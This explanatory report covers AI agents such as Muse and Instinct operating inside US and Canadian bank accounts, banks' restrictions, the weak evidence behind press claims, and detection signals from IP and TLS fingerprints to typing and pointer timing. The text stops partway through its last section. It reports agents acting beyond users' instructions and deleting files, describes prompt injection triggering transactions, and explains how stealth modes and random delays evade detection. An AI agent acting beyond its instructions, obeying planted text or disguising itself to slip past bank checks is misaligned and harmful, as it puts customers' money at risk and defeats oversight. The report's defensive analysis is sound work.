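# AI agents in US bank accounts: how banks detect them and tell bots from people (October 2026)

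## How an AI agent gets into a bank account

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a user, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and sending instructions. In October 2026 large US banks were detecting these agents inside customers' online accounts, according to an Axios report that CBS News covered in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Bankers call the agents "unvetted" because they came from outside companies and the banks had not reviewed or approved them. In many cases the customer had handed over a username or password, Axios reporter Madison Mills told CBS News.

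The term "AI agent" does not yet have a settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Agents are usually contrasted with chatbots. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email as the example: a chatbot helps draft a message, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's email, work out a reply and send it. In banking, a chatbot can explain how to set up a transfer, and an agent can set one up.

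Agents also differ from the scripts that have automated websites for decades, which repeat steps a programmer wrote in advance. An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language ("pay the water bill") and works in a loop. The AI model receives the current page as text or a picture and picks the next click or keystroke. The browser carries it out and sends the new page back to the model. The customer sets the goal but usually has not approved or even foreseen each step.

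Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a consumer agent of this kind. It topped the App Store rankings in ten days, PYMNTS reported in *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). Adults message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse runs in the cloud on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), with its own browser. It can open web pages, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) notes that money management was a focus of the launch.

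Some reports, such as Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, name Instinct alongside Muse. Instinct comes from Spear Street Technology, not Meta, and the company is led by Noah Shinn, a former scientist at the AI customer-service firm Sierra, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*. At the start of October 2026, new users still needed an invitation. Investors had just put $1 billion into the company at a valuation of $10 billion, according to *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

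### What a bank checks at login

Online banking in the US mostly relies on a password, a one-time code and a known device, though the details vary by bank. The password shows that whoever is logging in knows a secret. The bank sends the code by text message or email, or an app on the customer's phone generates it. Entering the code shows that the same party can read the customer's phone or mailbox. To recognise a device, the bank looks for a small file that it stored in the browser on an earlier visit. It may also compare the device fingerprint, a set of technical traits of the browser, device and connection. The bank often accepts the password alone from a device it recognises, and usually asks for a code if it doesn't recognise the device.

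Banks built these checks to keep out thieves, who normally lack the customer's phone and laptop. The checks are much less effective against a helper the customer wants to let in, because the customer can pass on the password and read out the code. None of them tests whether a person is at the keyboard.

After a successful login, the bank's server gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with every later request. The session lasts until the customer logs out or the bank ends it after some minutes of inactivity, and the bank treats every request during the session as the customer's. Many banks require a step-up check, an extra proof of identity or consent, before a risky action such as paying someone new. Most other requests need only the cookie.

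### A remote browser with the customer's password

The most direct way for an agent to get into a bank account is to log in as the customer. The agent opens the bank's login page in a browser running on a cloud computer. The customer either gives the agent a username and password or types them into that browser, and the agent submits them. Because the bank does not recognise the browser, it sends a code to the customer's phone. The customer forwards the code to the agent, which uses it to enter the account. If the bank then treats the cloud browser as a known device, the next login may not require a code.

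Some agents need less help from the user. Instinct has its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, and can read verification codes itself, 虎嗅网 reported. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), users may give the assistant usernames and passwords to sign in to other accounts for them, and may also give it access to their email. If a user does both and the bank emails its codes, the agent can get both the password and the code, so requiring the code adds little security.

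Inside the session, the agent can do whatever the website lets the customer do. It can read statements and, on most sites, also move money, add payees and change contact details, subject to any step-up checks. The customer cannot give the agent a password that only lets it view balances.

The bank receives a correct password and a correct code from a browser it has not seen before, probably connecting from a data centre rather than a home or mobile network. Nothing in an ordinary login identifies the agent or the company that runs it.

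Meta keeps the passwords that people give Muse in secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them. A separate agent called Sentinel, running on the same virtual machine, has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as a purchase, and it keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. It can do lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta also plans to support 1Password, a password manager, so that Muse can use logins a person already has.

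Meta's announcement did not specifically mention bank logins. If a customer uses Muse to log in to a bank, these safeguards operate between the customer and Meta. They may well prevent mistakes and leaks, but the bank receives the same password the customer would have typed, and at launch Meta announced no way for a bank to check the approvals or the record.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, does not allow outside agents to access accounts with customers' credentials when it detects them trying, a spokesperson told Hong. The bank can therefore enforce this rule only against agents it detects. Bank of America has told customers to stop sharing banking passwords with agents, as Collins reported in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (2026).

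### The customer's own browser

An agent can also take over a browser tab after the customer has logged in to the bank on their own laptop, entering the password and any code themselves. The agent may be built into the browser or added as an extension. Google, for example, has added agent features to Chrome. The customer doesn't have to give the agent their password. When the agent clicks, the browser attaches the session cookie, so the request reaches the bank from the customer's usual device and connection, in a session the customer opened.

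The agent can do anything the open session permits, but a step-up check that needs a tap on the customer's phone will stop it until the customer responds. This is one reason such checks matter more here than the login does.

This method probably gives the bank the least evidence of an agent. The customer logs in personally, using the real password, code and device. The typing and clicking afterwards may still differ from those in an ordinary visit.

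An attacker can also misuse an agent in the customer's own browser without stealing a password. Google describes indirect prompt injection as the primary new threat to browsers with agents in them. The attacker plants text in a page, message or document, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. The text can be in a user review, and Google lists starting financial transactions among the things it could cause an agent to do. Remote browsers face the same threat, but in the customer's own browser, an agent may be reading other sites while a banking session is open in another tab. A planted instruction could then reach the account unless the browser isolates the banking session from those sites.

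### A data link through an aggregator

Customers can connect an app to an account without giving the app their password by using a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that passes customers' bank data to other apps with their consent. The customer picks the bank from a list inside the app and approves the connection. The app then collects data with an access token, a digital pass that allows only specified uses and can be revoked. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the finance features of Muse, Meta's AI agent, use Plaid to get balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information.

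An agent can do much less here than in a browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT had read-only access when its Plaid link began, so it could see balances and transactions but not move money, as The Paypers reported in *OpenAI and Plaid partner to offer personalised financial advice*. Instinct gained a read-only link on 18 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). An agent can use this data to work out which credit card to pay off first and whether the checking account will cover the payment. The customer still has to make the payment or let the agent make it some other way.

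When a request carries a token, the bank knows that it comes from an aggregator it recognizes, through a channel meant for software, and with the customer's consent. The bank therefore doesn't have to guess whether a person is present. Once the data leaves, the bank can't see how it is used, including by the AI model. Still, JPMorgan's spokesperson told Hong that the bank supports this kind of access, and in the same statement ruled out agents using customers' credentials.

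### A phone call

Agents with a synthetic voice can phone businesses. Grok Bot calls companies, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls, as PYMNTS reported in *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). The evidence that agents are phoning banks is weaker. InternetUA's *Дзвінки в кол-центри і самовільні перекази* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report, cites Axios's sources as saying that banks had found agents contacting their call centres.

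An AI agent's phone call to a bank would go much like a customer's. The agent works through the menu and reaches an employee, who asks for proof of identity. Depending on the bank, that may be a date of birth, part of a Social Security number, the answer to a security question or a code sent to the customer's phone. The agent answers with information the customer has given it. It can then ask for anything the bank lets its phone staff do, which may be only reading out a balance or may include disputing a charge, replacing a card or making a transfer.

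When an agent phones the bank, the bank has a phone number, a voice and a set of answers to examine, but no browser, device or pointer movement. A call from the agent's own number will not match the one on file, but customers also call from work or from a relative's phone. An employee can ask whether the caller is a machine, though how far the bank can trust the answer depends on how the agent's makers designed it.

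### Three questions for the bank

One product can use several of these routes. Instinct can sign in with a customer's password, has its own phone number and, since November, has had a read-only link through Plaid. A bank that accepts the Plaid link still has to decide whether to allow the password sign-in. It has to judge each session or call separately, by answering three questions.

An aggregator's token is designed for use by software, so the bank knows that software is driving the session. In a browser, the bank has to infer this, and a person it mistakes for an agent may lose access to their own money. Even a correct inference doesn't show that anything is wrong, since password managers also fill in login forms and most people who use them are who they appear to be.

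A customer's AI assistant and a criminal's agent with a stolen password can submit the same credentials and request the same pages, so these may not show the bank whose agent it is. Even when the customer authorized the agent, the bank may want to know which company runs it, because that company holds the password and would have to help if something went wrong.

Letting an agent into an account does not authorise everything it does there. A straying agent, often called "rogue" in press reports, has the customer's authorisation but does something the customer did not ask for. A hijacked agent follows someone else's instructions, for example after a prompt injection. Even people who know the technology well can have an agent stray. In its story on Muse, Axios recalled a post by Summer Yue, who works at Meta, saying that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave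 it access to her email.

Suppose an agent sends $400 from a customer's account to a new payee. The customer may have asked for the payment, the agent may have misread a request to prepare it and hold it until Friday, or the payee's details may have come from a forged invoice. The bank's server receives much the same requests in each case, and the customer and the agent's operator, not the bank, have the conversation that would explain them. According to InternetUA's summary, a bank executive told Axios that it is hard to tell individual agents apart and hard to establish whether they are following the customer's instructions or have gone out of control.

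## What the banks reported in October 2026, and how good the evidence is

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab had described limits on outside AI agents before Axios reported on 22 October 2026 that such agents were operating inside customers' accounts. The evidence for the limits is strong, because the firms or their chief executives stated them publicly. The evidence about what agents have done inside accounts is much weaker, because most of it comes from unnamed sources.

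### The limits announced from 13 to 17 October

On JPMorgan's earnings call on 13 October, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent", because the risk to clients and to JPMorgan was too great, and that it was building tools to protect customers, Hong reported. He also warned of "rogue agents" and added that "it could be thousands of them", as McKay (2026) recounts in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*. "Thousands" was a guess at what might come, and Dimon did not say how many agents the bank had found.

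His wording does not rule out agents that JPMorgan might approve later. But a spokesperson told CNBC that, for the time being, the bank blocked all external agents from acting for retail customers. Customers can still share their data through open banking providers such as aggregators.

Bank of America's position came out in a CNBC interview on 14 October. The bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorised, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved. *美银、花旗出手限制AI Agent*, a brief from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, names chief executive Brian Moynihan as the source and describes him as only hinting at the limits.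 Neither article makes clear whether the bank stops agents at login or only when they try to pay someone. By 28 October, the bank had also emailed customers its warning about sharing passwords, according to *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026).

Citi has a more specific rule, which the Financial Times reported and other outlets had picked up by 17 October. Citi does not allow third-party AI agents or assistants to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly within its digital banking platforms. Customers can give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access. According to Albu's account of the same news, Wall Street executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Its source for the contacts is an unnamed person, and the Fed declined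 to comment. Besides their concerns about fraud, banks were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on an earnings call on 15 October that the firm was blocking "unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients". Cohen (2026) reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that clients may instead connect an AI model through Schwab's own channel, where the firm controls the login and decides what the model can do. The model cannot move money, but some clients already use it to place trades, and Wurster said their number was growing.

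His remarks to Bloomberg TV the next day only partly fit this. He said Schwab was still preparing to let outside models look up balances and do research. He may have been talking about different products, since the trading clients use Schwab's programming interfaces as well as AI models. He also told Yahoo Finance that letting agents make decisions without human approval was "a leap too far."

By 19 October the trade publication PYMNTS had described the four firms, in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), as agreeing that outside agents may read balances through authorised connections but may not move customers' money. This fairly summarises what the firms have in common, but it leaves out the trading at Schwab and the vagueness at Bank of America. Other firms took the opposite approach. The brokerage Robinhood, for example, announced in May that customers could connect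 third-party agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction.

### The Axios report and what followed

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, reported that agents were already inside accounts and that some were attempting actions that appeared to be independent of the user's instructions. The chief executives had not said this. Agents had also contacted call centres in other cases. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. Mills's sources said many banks could not tell whether an agent's activity in an account was what the user wanted.

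Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks that were "racing to contain agent risks". She wrote that "some" banks knew of unauthorised access but didn't say which, so readers can't match any incident to a bank. Her sources said that banks were preparing "day after" plans for quickly securing accounts or restoring customers' access to them.

Only two spokespeople appear in the article. The one for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, advised customers never to share their login details. The other, from Morgan Stanley, denied having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but Mills's sources told her that the bank had started to block third-party agents.

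Reuters followed up within a day, and the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News reprinted its story as *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026). Two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that major banks had been blocking outside agents from operating in accounts and making transactions. A person in the banking industry said that some customers had shared their login details with agents, and that banks typically flagged and blocked the resulting transactions. These accounts support Mills's claims about shared passwords and blocking. Reuters credited Axios for the claim that agents had acted independently of their instructions and offered no source of its own.

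It is less clear whether Wells Fargo restricts agents. Mills did not include it among the banks that do, but *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), by the newsletter writer Linas Beliūnas, lists it with five other firms that had acted since mid-October. The only concrete measure he gives for Wells Fargo is a change of terms under which, from 24 November, the bank treats an agent's actions as the customer's own. Such a term assigns responsibility for the agent's actions but does not necessarily block the agent. According to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), Citi, PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms by 21 November.

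On 26 October the Russian radio station Kommersant FM carried a commentary by Yana Lubnina, *«Банкам пока сложно отличить человека от бота»* ("Banks still find it hard to tell a person from a bot", 2026). It relies on Axios for its account of the US banks, so it does not count as separate confirmation. Lubnina also reports that JPMorgan's management had warned that sharing login details with an agent involves a "transfer of liability" to the customer, and that the consulting firm McKinsey had warned that agents could come between banks and their customers and draw deposits away. Academics, she says, are considering "correlated behaviour", in which many agents decide to make the same transfer at the same time. These are forecasts about the financial system and do not show whether an agent had gone beyond its instructions in anyone's account by October.

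### Canadian banks

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank, announced a block on Muse on 27 October, five days after the Axios report. Its chief executive, Dave McKay, had told Bloomberg TV the week before that RBC was considering one. The heads of technology and of personal banking announced the decision in a memo to all staff, according to 中财网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026). They wrote that they had decided after a full security review, and that allowing the access could create unacceptable risks for clients, including agents going beyond what the client expected, as well as legal exposure.

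A spokesperson confirmed the next day that the bank was blocking third-party personal AI agents from having "direct access to authenticated RBC digital properties", meaning the pages behind the login, including online banking. The word "direct" may mean that agents could still get access through a data link, though the bank's statement did not mention one. The spokesperson acknowledged that the decision might disappoint the small portion of clients who used these tools.

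As worded, BMO's rule is broader. Its spokesperson said the bank does not permit AI agents to access its digital properties or execute transactions, without specifying whose agents. Both statements come from a Canadian Press story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). Neither bank cited an incident in its own accounts.

When the Canadian Press published that story, TD had not responded and the agency was still waiting for replies from CIBC, National Bank and Scotiabank. By the next morning, Lagerquist's *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (2026) listed TD and CIBC among the banks blocking agents, and MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) still listed them on 2 November. Some banks had not banned agents and were only taking first steps to limit them, according to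 Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* (2026).

### "Unauthorised", "unvetted" and "rogue"

Some of the apparent conflicts between these accounts come from three words that speakers use in different senses.

"Unauthorised" can mean that either the bank or the customer has not authorised the agent. Mills means the bank, since the user has generally given permission and login credentials, but most banks require people to log in to their own accounts. Reuters' industry source meant the customer, saying that a transaction cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. The same payment can therefore be unauthorised in the Axios report and authorised in the Reuters one. Under US law on electronic transfers, who bears a loss depends on whether the customer authorised the transfer.

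"Unvetted" is narrower and less problematic because it doesn't indicate whether the customer wanted the agent or whether the agent behaved well. An unvetted agent may have only looked up a balance at the customer's request.

The word "rogue" has the widest range of meanings. Wurster told financial advisers on 28 October that Schwab was stopping "rogue agents" from logging in "on the client's behalf", which would include an obedient assistant the client had asked to check a balance. A bank executive who spoke to Mills contrasted an agent a user had authorised with one that had "gone rogue and gained access to a customer account", which sounds more like a break-in. In other reports the word means an agent that strays from its instructions. It also had associations from outside banking, since Hong's article on Dimon uses it for AI agents that had gained unauthorised access to a public Medicare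 statistics service.

So Morgan Stanley could have seen no "rogue" agents and still have seen many that followed instructions and used shared passwords. The person who spoke to Reuters went further, saying the bank had seen no "unauthorized or rogue" agents. If "unauthorized" had Mills's meaning, the bank had found no outside agents at all and was blocking them as a precaution. If it had the other meaning, agents sent by customers might still have been logging in. Either way, Morgan Stanley's decision to block agents isn't evidence that it had a problem with them.

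### Are customers sending agents into their accounts?

There is good evidence that customers are trying to use AI agents in their bank accounts. Wurster described the attempts publicly under his own name, Reuters' industry source described shared passwords, and several people told Mills the same. RBC's remark about clients who use the tools also supports this.

Schwab is also the only one of these firms whose chief executive gave figures. On the earnings call of 15 October, Wurster said that he received a daily report of how often the firm had blocked each agent, and that it was "not many". On Bloomberg TV the next day, he said that blocks of the big agents were "in the tens and twenties" per week. On 28 October, he told the advisers that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week.

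These figures are too imprecise to show that blocked attempts doubled in under two weeks. Wurster was speaking off the cuff each time, and it is unclear whether the first figure covered one agent or all the big ones together. The figures also count blocked attempts, so an agent that fails and tries again may be counted twice, and the total doesn't show how many clients were involved.

Even so, the numbers are small. Meta said on 21 October that people in the US had downloaded Muse more than ten million times in its first forty days (Wright, 2026, *Blindsided by AI Agents, Big Banks Scramble to Beef Up Security*). Most of those people are presumably not Schwab clients, and connections made through an aggregator would not be counted as blocked logins. But if Muse users commonly handed over their brokerage passwords, a firm of Schwab's size would probably see more than a few dozen attempts a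 week.

Wurster concluded that clients have little interest in giving agents their credentials. He had a reason to stress this, because fear of Muse had sent Schwab's shares down more than 6% in a single session. His figures also leave out any agents Schwab failed to notice, and agents in a client's own browser are probably the easiest to miss. By contrast, PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" already treated AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. But those are heavy users, and a person can ask a chatbot for help with a budget without giving it a password.

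### Do agents get in, and can banks tell?

Blocked logins are evidence only of agents that were kept out. The evidence that others got in comes from Mills's unnamed sources and the Reuters source's remark about flagged transactions, which suggests that some agents got far enough to attempt one. It would be surprising if none had got in, since a customer can easily help an agent through the login, but there is no public figure to base an estimate of the number on.

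Mills's sources and Reuters' source seem to disagree about how well banks cope with AI agents. According to the Axios report, banks are having to block agents because it is difficult to tell a person from a bot. Without further explanation this is odd, since a bank can only block the agents it has recognised. Reuters' source said banks "typically" catch the transactions. Wurster went further and spoke of a particular agent as if Schwab could tell one product from another.

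Both could be right. Recognising that software is at work is a different task from knowing what the customer told it to do, and the strongest statements in the Axios report about difficulty concern the second task. Banks also use different systems, and some agents are easier to recognise than others. But "typically" may not be reliable, because a bank has no direct way to count the transactions it failed to flag. The source may have been describing what happens after a bank notices an agent, which would tell us little about how often banks notice them.

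### Have agents acted against instructions?

This is the most serious claim in the coverage and has the least support. It rests on what people told Mills, and she cautiously wrote that agents were "attempting" actions that "appear" to be independent of instructions. She didn't name a bank, give an amount of money or describe an example of such an action in an account. Four days later, Beliūnas noted that the most alarming claims in her report were still unverified.

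Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is what the user wanted, so it is unclear how they know that some of it was not. A customer might have complained afterwards, or the agent might have done something that no customer would plausibly ask for. Either would be reasonable grounds, but Mills does not say what her sources relied on. The agents may have strayed from their instructions, been hijacked, or followed instructions that the bank never saw.

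The calls to call centres are weaker evidence that agents act without instructions than some retellings suggest. Mills wrote that agents "contact call centers or appear to take actions independent of user instructions", so the agents that called may have been doing what they were told, such as disputing a fee. Lubnina's column presents the calls as an example of machines acting independently of their owners. She also says that agents write letters to managers, but the Axios article doesn't mention this and she names no source for it.

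Other outlets made similar changes as the story spread. CBS News wrote that some of the biggest US financial institutions "say" customers had given agents access, although Mills's information came from unnamed people. MobileSyrup told Canadian readers that US banks had "reported" unauthorised activity. 中财网 treated US cases of agents bypassing their instructions as established fact. These reports probably all go back to Mills's sources, though a reader who saw them all might think that several newsrooms had confirmed the claim separately.

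The claim may still be true. Agents do stray in other settings, bank staff have good reasons not to discuss security incidents under their own names, and Mills spoke to several people. Her report gives a bank enough reason to look for straying agents in its own accounts, but no basis for estimating how common they are.

### Has anyone lost money?

Neither Axios nor Reuters reported an amount lost or identified a customer who had lost money to an agent. Lubnina said the banks were saying little about data leaks or large payments made by agents. RBC's memo and Dimon's remarks are about what agents might do.

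This is only weak evidence that losses were small. Muse had been available for about six weeks when Mills's report appeared, and a customer may take a while to notice a wrong payment and dispute it. The bank would then have to recognise that an agent made the payment. If the agent used the customer's password and the customer does not mention the agent, the case may look like ordinary fraud or the customer's own mistake, so a bank that has trouble detecting agents will also have trouble measuring the losses they cause.

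## Signs that software is driving the session

A bank's server receives an online session as a series of requests from an internet address. A script on the page can also record details of the browser and the timing of each keystroke, click and scroll. To find agents, the bank compares these records with those of a person using an ordinary browser and looks for differences. This method applies only to sessions in a browser or an app, not to phone calls or aggregators' data links.

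Most public evidence on how well such detection works comes from academic tests in 2026. Researchers typically built websites, sent AI agents and people to them, and trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) to tell the visitors apart. None of these tests used bank traffic.

### Network address

Every request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Commercial databases record who runs each block of addresses and whether it belongs to a home internet provider, a mobile network or a data centre. Customers mostly bank from homes, offices and phones, but an agent in a remote browser runs on a server, so its requests often come from a data centre.

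Some remote agents don't fit this pattern. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI agents to test sites and looked up their IP addresses in a database. It classed 88% of the addresses used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as data-centre addresses. For the cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, the figure was 2% or less, because those services send their traffic through home connections in the US.

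An agent on the customer's own computer uses the customer's usual connection, so a home IP address is little evidence that a person is driving the session. A data-centre address is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof of an agent. A customer who uses a VPN, which passes traffic through another company's servers, may also appear to be in a data centre.

### Encrypted connection and request headers

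Before a page loads, the browser and the server set up an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. The browser's first message lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software that sends it, and tools such as JA4 condense it into a short fingerprint. Each request also carries headers, lines of text that include the browser's name and version. The bank can check whether the named browser normally produces that fingerprint, and a simple script with headers that name Chrome usually fails this check.

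Many AI agents pass TLS fingerprint checks because most agents drive real browsers. In Fayolle's tests, agents running on the researchers' laptops often had the same TLS fingerprint as a person using Chrome on those laptops. Most of the cloud agents had their own distinctive fingerprints.

Mismatches still occur. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 13% of Skyvern's connections had a feature seen in no other agent it covered, which suggests that a second program besides Chrome was sending some of the requests. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers contradicted each other in ways that no real browser would produce. For example, a request for an image inside a page might carry a header indicating that it did not come from any page. Another agent, AutoGen, usually sent requests in which two headers named different browsers.

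Some differences between fingerprints come from the computer rather than the agent. Chrome lists its encryption methods in a different order depending on whether the processor has special circuits for one of them, so Kang's team could sort the agents into two groups that probably reflected only the computers they ran on. An agent that runs as an extension in the customer's Chrome normally leaves the TLS message and the headers to Chrome, so there is no mismatch to find.

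### Automation flags and browser settings

Once the page has loaded, a script can read browser properties such as `navigator.webdriver`, which exists to show that automation software is controlling the browser. Fayolle's team found that this flag and similar signs consistently revealed the standard automation tools that programmers have used for years. But whoever runs the browser can change such flags. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to fake and does not count them among the signals worth relying on.

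A browser that runs without a visible window may also include "HeadlessChrome" in its headers. Kang's team saw it in every request from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. But they ran Claude through a developer tool, and consumer products can look different. In Fayolle's tests, Claude's Chrome extension showed only the laptop's ordinary version of Chrome.

The script can also collect the screen size, number of processor cores, fonts, time zone and other settings that make up a device fingerprint. Rented computers often have unusual combinations of these settings. ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores in both Fayolle's tests and those in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). *FP-Agent* also found only one font on it, Calibri. Manus, a cloud agent that the paper lists as Meta's, had no installed fonts and kept its clock on UTC. A real customer might have any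 one of these settings, but few would have all of them.

Browser Use and another tool, Crawl4AI, have "stealth" modes meant to make them look more like ordinary visitors. Fayolle's team found that these modes often made the tools easier to detect, in part because a changed setting no longer matched the others.

However, settings describe the computer rather than its user. Wang's team recorded identical fingerprints from Browser Use, Claude's extension and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser when all three ran on the same Mac.

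### Known devices and the bank's phone app

An unfamiliar device is useful evidence of an agent in a cloud browser, but customers also look unfamiliar when they buy a new laptop or clear their cookies. The evidence may also appear only at the first login, because ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw kept cookies from one session to the next in Fayolle's tests. Claude's extension could use the cookies already in the user's browser, so a bank would recognise the device from the start.

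A bank can use a stronger check, called attestation, in its own phone app. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity can provide a signed statement that the app and device are genuine. The bank's server verifies the signature before it accepts a request. An altered copy of the app, or one on a simulated phone in a data centre, should fail this check.

Attestation does not show who is operating the app, or whether it is a person, so software operating the customer's real phone could pass. An agent in a remote browser never opens the app, so attestation affects it only if the bank requires the app for some step, such as approving a payment. The customer then has to take part, but may approve the request without looking closely at it.

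Websites have fewer options of this kind. Fayolle's team expects them to make more use of hardware-backed signals such as Private Access Tokens, which let a site check that a request comes from a genuine device without learning who owns it. These tokens would help against some remote browsers, but not much against an agent on the customer's own laptop, since that is a genuine device.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

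Behavioural biometrics recognise a particular user, or spot software, from typing, scrolling and pointer movements. These signals matter most for agents because the script on the bank's page records the same events whether the browser is running in a data centre or on the customer's laptop.

The script records when each key goes down and comes up. Wang's team found that Browser Use left about 5 milliseconds between keys and held each one for about 10. Manus held each key for 53 milliseconds, which is closer to human typing, but left just over 1 millisecond between keys. People typed much more slowly and far less regularly. They also often pressed the next key before releasing the last one, which a simple typing program does not do.

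Several agents did not type by default. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported that it was on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude's extension put text straight into the field without keystrokes, but typed when the researchers asked it to.

The agents also scrolled differently from people, moving the page in jumps rather than smoothly. Some jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, probably because they could read the page's underlying code. Others went down in short steps, which would make sense for an agent that looks at a new screenshot after each step.

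Pointer movement gave some of the clearest evidence. A person moves the mouse across the screen in a curved path with many recorded positions, while automation software can send a click straight to a location. In Wang's tests, every agent's pointer jumped directly to its target. Kang's team reported more than 150 pixels of pointer travel on one page for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and described it as actual movement between clicks. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because adding up the distances between recorded positions would count a jump as travel.

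Choudhary's team traced the difference to the automation software rather than the AI model. In their data, two measurements were enough to find every agent session: how often the pointer reported a new position, and how much the length of mouse clicks varied. This helps banks because agents built on different models often use the same automation software, but a change in that software could weaken the signal for many agents at once.

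People can produce records similar to those of software. A password manager fills in a login form without keystrokes, and many customers paste account numbers. Someone who uses a screen reader or only a keyboard may hardly move the pointer. Phones have no pointer to track, so a detector trained on desktop browsers would need different evidence there.

The bank also has to observe enough behaviour before it can judge a session. The accuracy of Wang's classifier levelled off after roughly one minute of activity when it used both behavioural and browser data, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. An agent that only looks up a balance could finish before then.

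### Pauses while the model decides

The classifier still found every agent after Choudhary's team removed four measurements designed to capture long pauses followed by quick bursts of clicks and typing. The team had expected this pattern because an agent waits for its AI model before it acts.

Timing worked better for telling agents apart from one another than for telling them from people. Kang's team trained a classifier on timing alone to sort sessions into ten groups: six agents, three conventional web crawlers and people. It classified 86% of sessions correctly but did worst on people, with an F1 score of only 0.54 out of 1. The F1 score falls when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it. People also stop to read a page, answer the door or look for their phone, so their pauses can overlap with those of agents.

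In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used pauses to identify which of 14 AI models was choosing the actions when all of them ran in the same agent software. Timing was the main clue, and the best-identified model reached an F1 score of 96%. The researchers assumed that the site had already identified the visitor as an agent and included no human sessions, so the study didn't measure how often people would be mistaken for agents. Without retraining, the classifier fell to near chance when the models ran in different agent software.

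Random delays between actions made Lugoloobi's classifier much less accurate. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the loss, because it then relied more on the agent's actions and less on their timing. A bank could use pauses to support other evidence, but pauses alone would be a poor reason to block a customer.

### The agent's own declaration

Some agents identify themselves. In Fayolle's tests, ChatGPT Agent added two headers to its requests, including a cryptographic signature that a website can check. Other agents give their name in the header that normally identifies the browser, or their operators publish the agents' IP addresses.

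A declaration that an agent is driving the session is strong evidence of software, since a customer has little reason to pose as an agent. A missing declaration is not evidence of a person. Wang's team noted, for example, that Browser Use, Comet, Skyvern and Atlas's agent did not sign their requests.

The researchers also tested the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. A bank that relied on such declarations would mainly stop agents whose operators had been open about them, and would give those operators a reason to be less open.

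### Why the customer's own browser is the hardest case

When an agent works in the customer's own browser, the network address, TLS fingerprint and cookie look normal because they are the customer's.

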